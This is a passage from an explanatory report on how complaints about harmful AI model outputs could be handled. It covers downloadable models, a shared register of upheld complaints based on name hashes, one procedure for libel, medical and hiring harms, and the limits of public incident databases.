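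A complaint about a downloaded model should go first to whoever runs the copy. A company that offers it to the public can add a filter or an instruction the same day. No complaint procedure will reach a student who runs it on her laptop, but normally she is the only one who reads its false answers.

Downloadable models have one advantage for complainants. An expert can obtain the exact version that produced an accusation and test it with thousands of questions without the provider's help. The version of ChatGPT that produced an accusation may no longer be available by the time anyone tests it.

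#### A shared register of corrections

Holmen would have to complain separately to every provider whose model might repeat the murder story. Providers could share a register of upheld complaints, so that one successful complaint applied to all of them.

An earlier usage policy for Apertus, quoted in the forum discussion *Apertus*, contained a simple version of this idea. The developers promised a downloadable file of hashes reflecting people's deletion requests. A hash is a string of characters calculated from a text, such as a name. A user's software can hash the names in an answer and block those that match the file, without receiving a readable list. For version 1.5, the developers say they currently provide no output filter.

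Hashes protect privacy only partly, because anyone who suspects that a particular man has complained can hash his name and look for it in the file. Misspelled names and namesakes cause the same problems as with any other name filter.

A register with more detail would be more useful but also more dangerous. A leak would expose people's names and the crimes that models had attributed to them. Passing on complaints can also be unlawful. In 2020 Sweden's data protection authority fined Google and criticised its practice of telling website owners which page it had removed from search results and who had asked. This was partly because an owner could then republish the page at a new address. If one provider wrongly upheld a politician's complaint about a true report, a shared register could remove the report from every major chatbot at once.

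The register should therefore list only complaints from private individuals who have agreed to the listing, and other providers should treat an entry as a reason to test their own models, not as an order to block a name. This would be slower, but each provider would catch some of the others' mistakes.

### One procedure for libel, medicine and hiring

A provider of a general-purpose model receives complaints that have little in common except that they concern the same model. By contrast, a bank's complaints staff deal with money, and a platform's moderators mostly decide whether a post may stay up.

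| Complaint | What the reviewer has to establish | What makes it urgent | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accusation | Whether any source supports it | Someone is about to act on it | Checking sources, defamation law |
| Dangerous medical advice | What the user described, and how a careful answer would have differed | Other patients may be getting the same advice | Medicine |
| Biased ranking | How the tool treats whole groups | The next round of hiring | Statistics, employment law |

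A single procedure spares complainants from having to classify their own cases. Some cases fall into two categories. If recruitment software falsely reports that a nurse has lost her licence, her complaint concerns both an accusation and a hiring decision, and separate offices might each send her to the other.

Applying the same rules to every complaint would produce bad decisions. A provider can sensibly ask for an official document when a model has invented someone's criminal record, but that request is useless when the model has told a patient to ignore chest pain. Reviewing cases one at a time works for libel but not for most discrimination. The best arrangement is a single complaint form and one person who stays in charge of each case, while specialists decide it under rules suited to the harm. Smaller providers could share specialists, since few will receive enough medical complaints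 to justify employing a doctor.

Speakers of low-resource languages may face the most errors, and they are also the least likely to find a reviewer who can read their complaint. In the Apertus tests, the models consistently warned users about harmful health advice except in one such language, the same one in which they accepted the invented lawsuit. A provider that offers its model in a language should be able to take complaints in that language, through an outside translator if necessary.

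### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents could reveal patterns that companies may miss because each receives only a few complaints. Popchanovska and colleagues combined 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They classified what companies, courts and regulators reportedly did after each incident, including compensation, restrictions on a product and denial. A complainant can use such a collection to see which remedies companies tend to offer after a certain kind of harm, and can cite those examples when a company says that nothing can be done.

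The databases are a poor guide to how often harm occurs. Each entry in the study is based on one media article, so cases no journalist has heard of, such as the rejected job applicant's, don't appear. The 9,705 entries cover many kinds of AI and several years, yet they amount to less than 0.3% of the 3.65 million harmful answers assumed for a single year in the illustration. Popchanovska and colleagues also stress that they recorded responses as reported, without verifying whether they were carried out or worked.

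Entries can contain errors. The OECD's *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations*, which covers Holmen's case, has an AI-written summary and explanations. The articles filed under it include two about research linking ChatGPT use to loneliness and one about pupils who let AI do their homework. According to one explanation, Holmen took legal action for defamation, but Noyb had actually complained to a data protection authority. Anyone counting articles to judge an incident's importance would get the wrong number, and a chatbot that retrieved the page could repeat its errors.

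Complaint records would be a better source than news. Providers and large deployers could report every upheld complaint to a public database in a common format. Each report would give the model version, the language, the kind of harm, the repair and the result of the retest, but not the complainant's name. Companies will object that those with the most accessible complaint forms would look worst. To address this, the database could also show how many errors each company found through its own tests, so that a company with few complaints and no tests would not be mistaken for a safe one.
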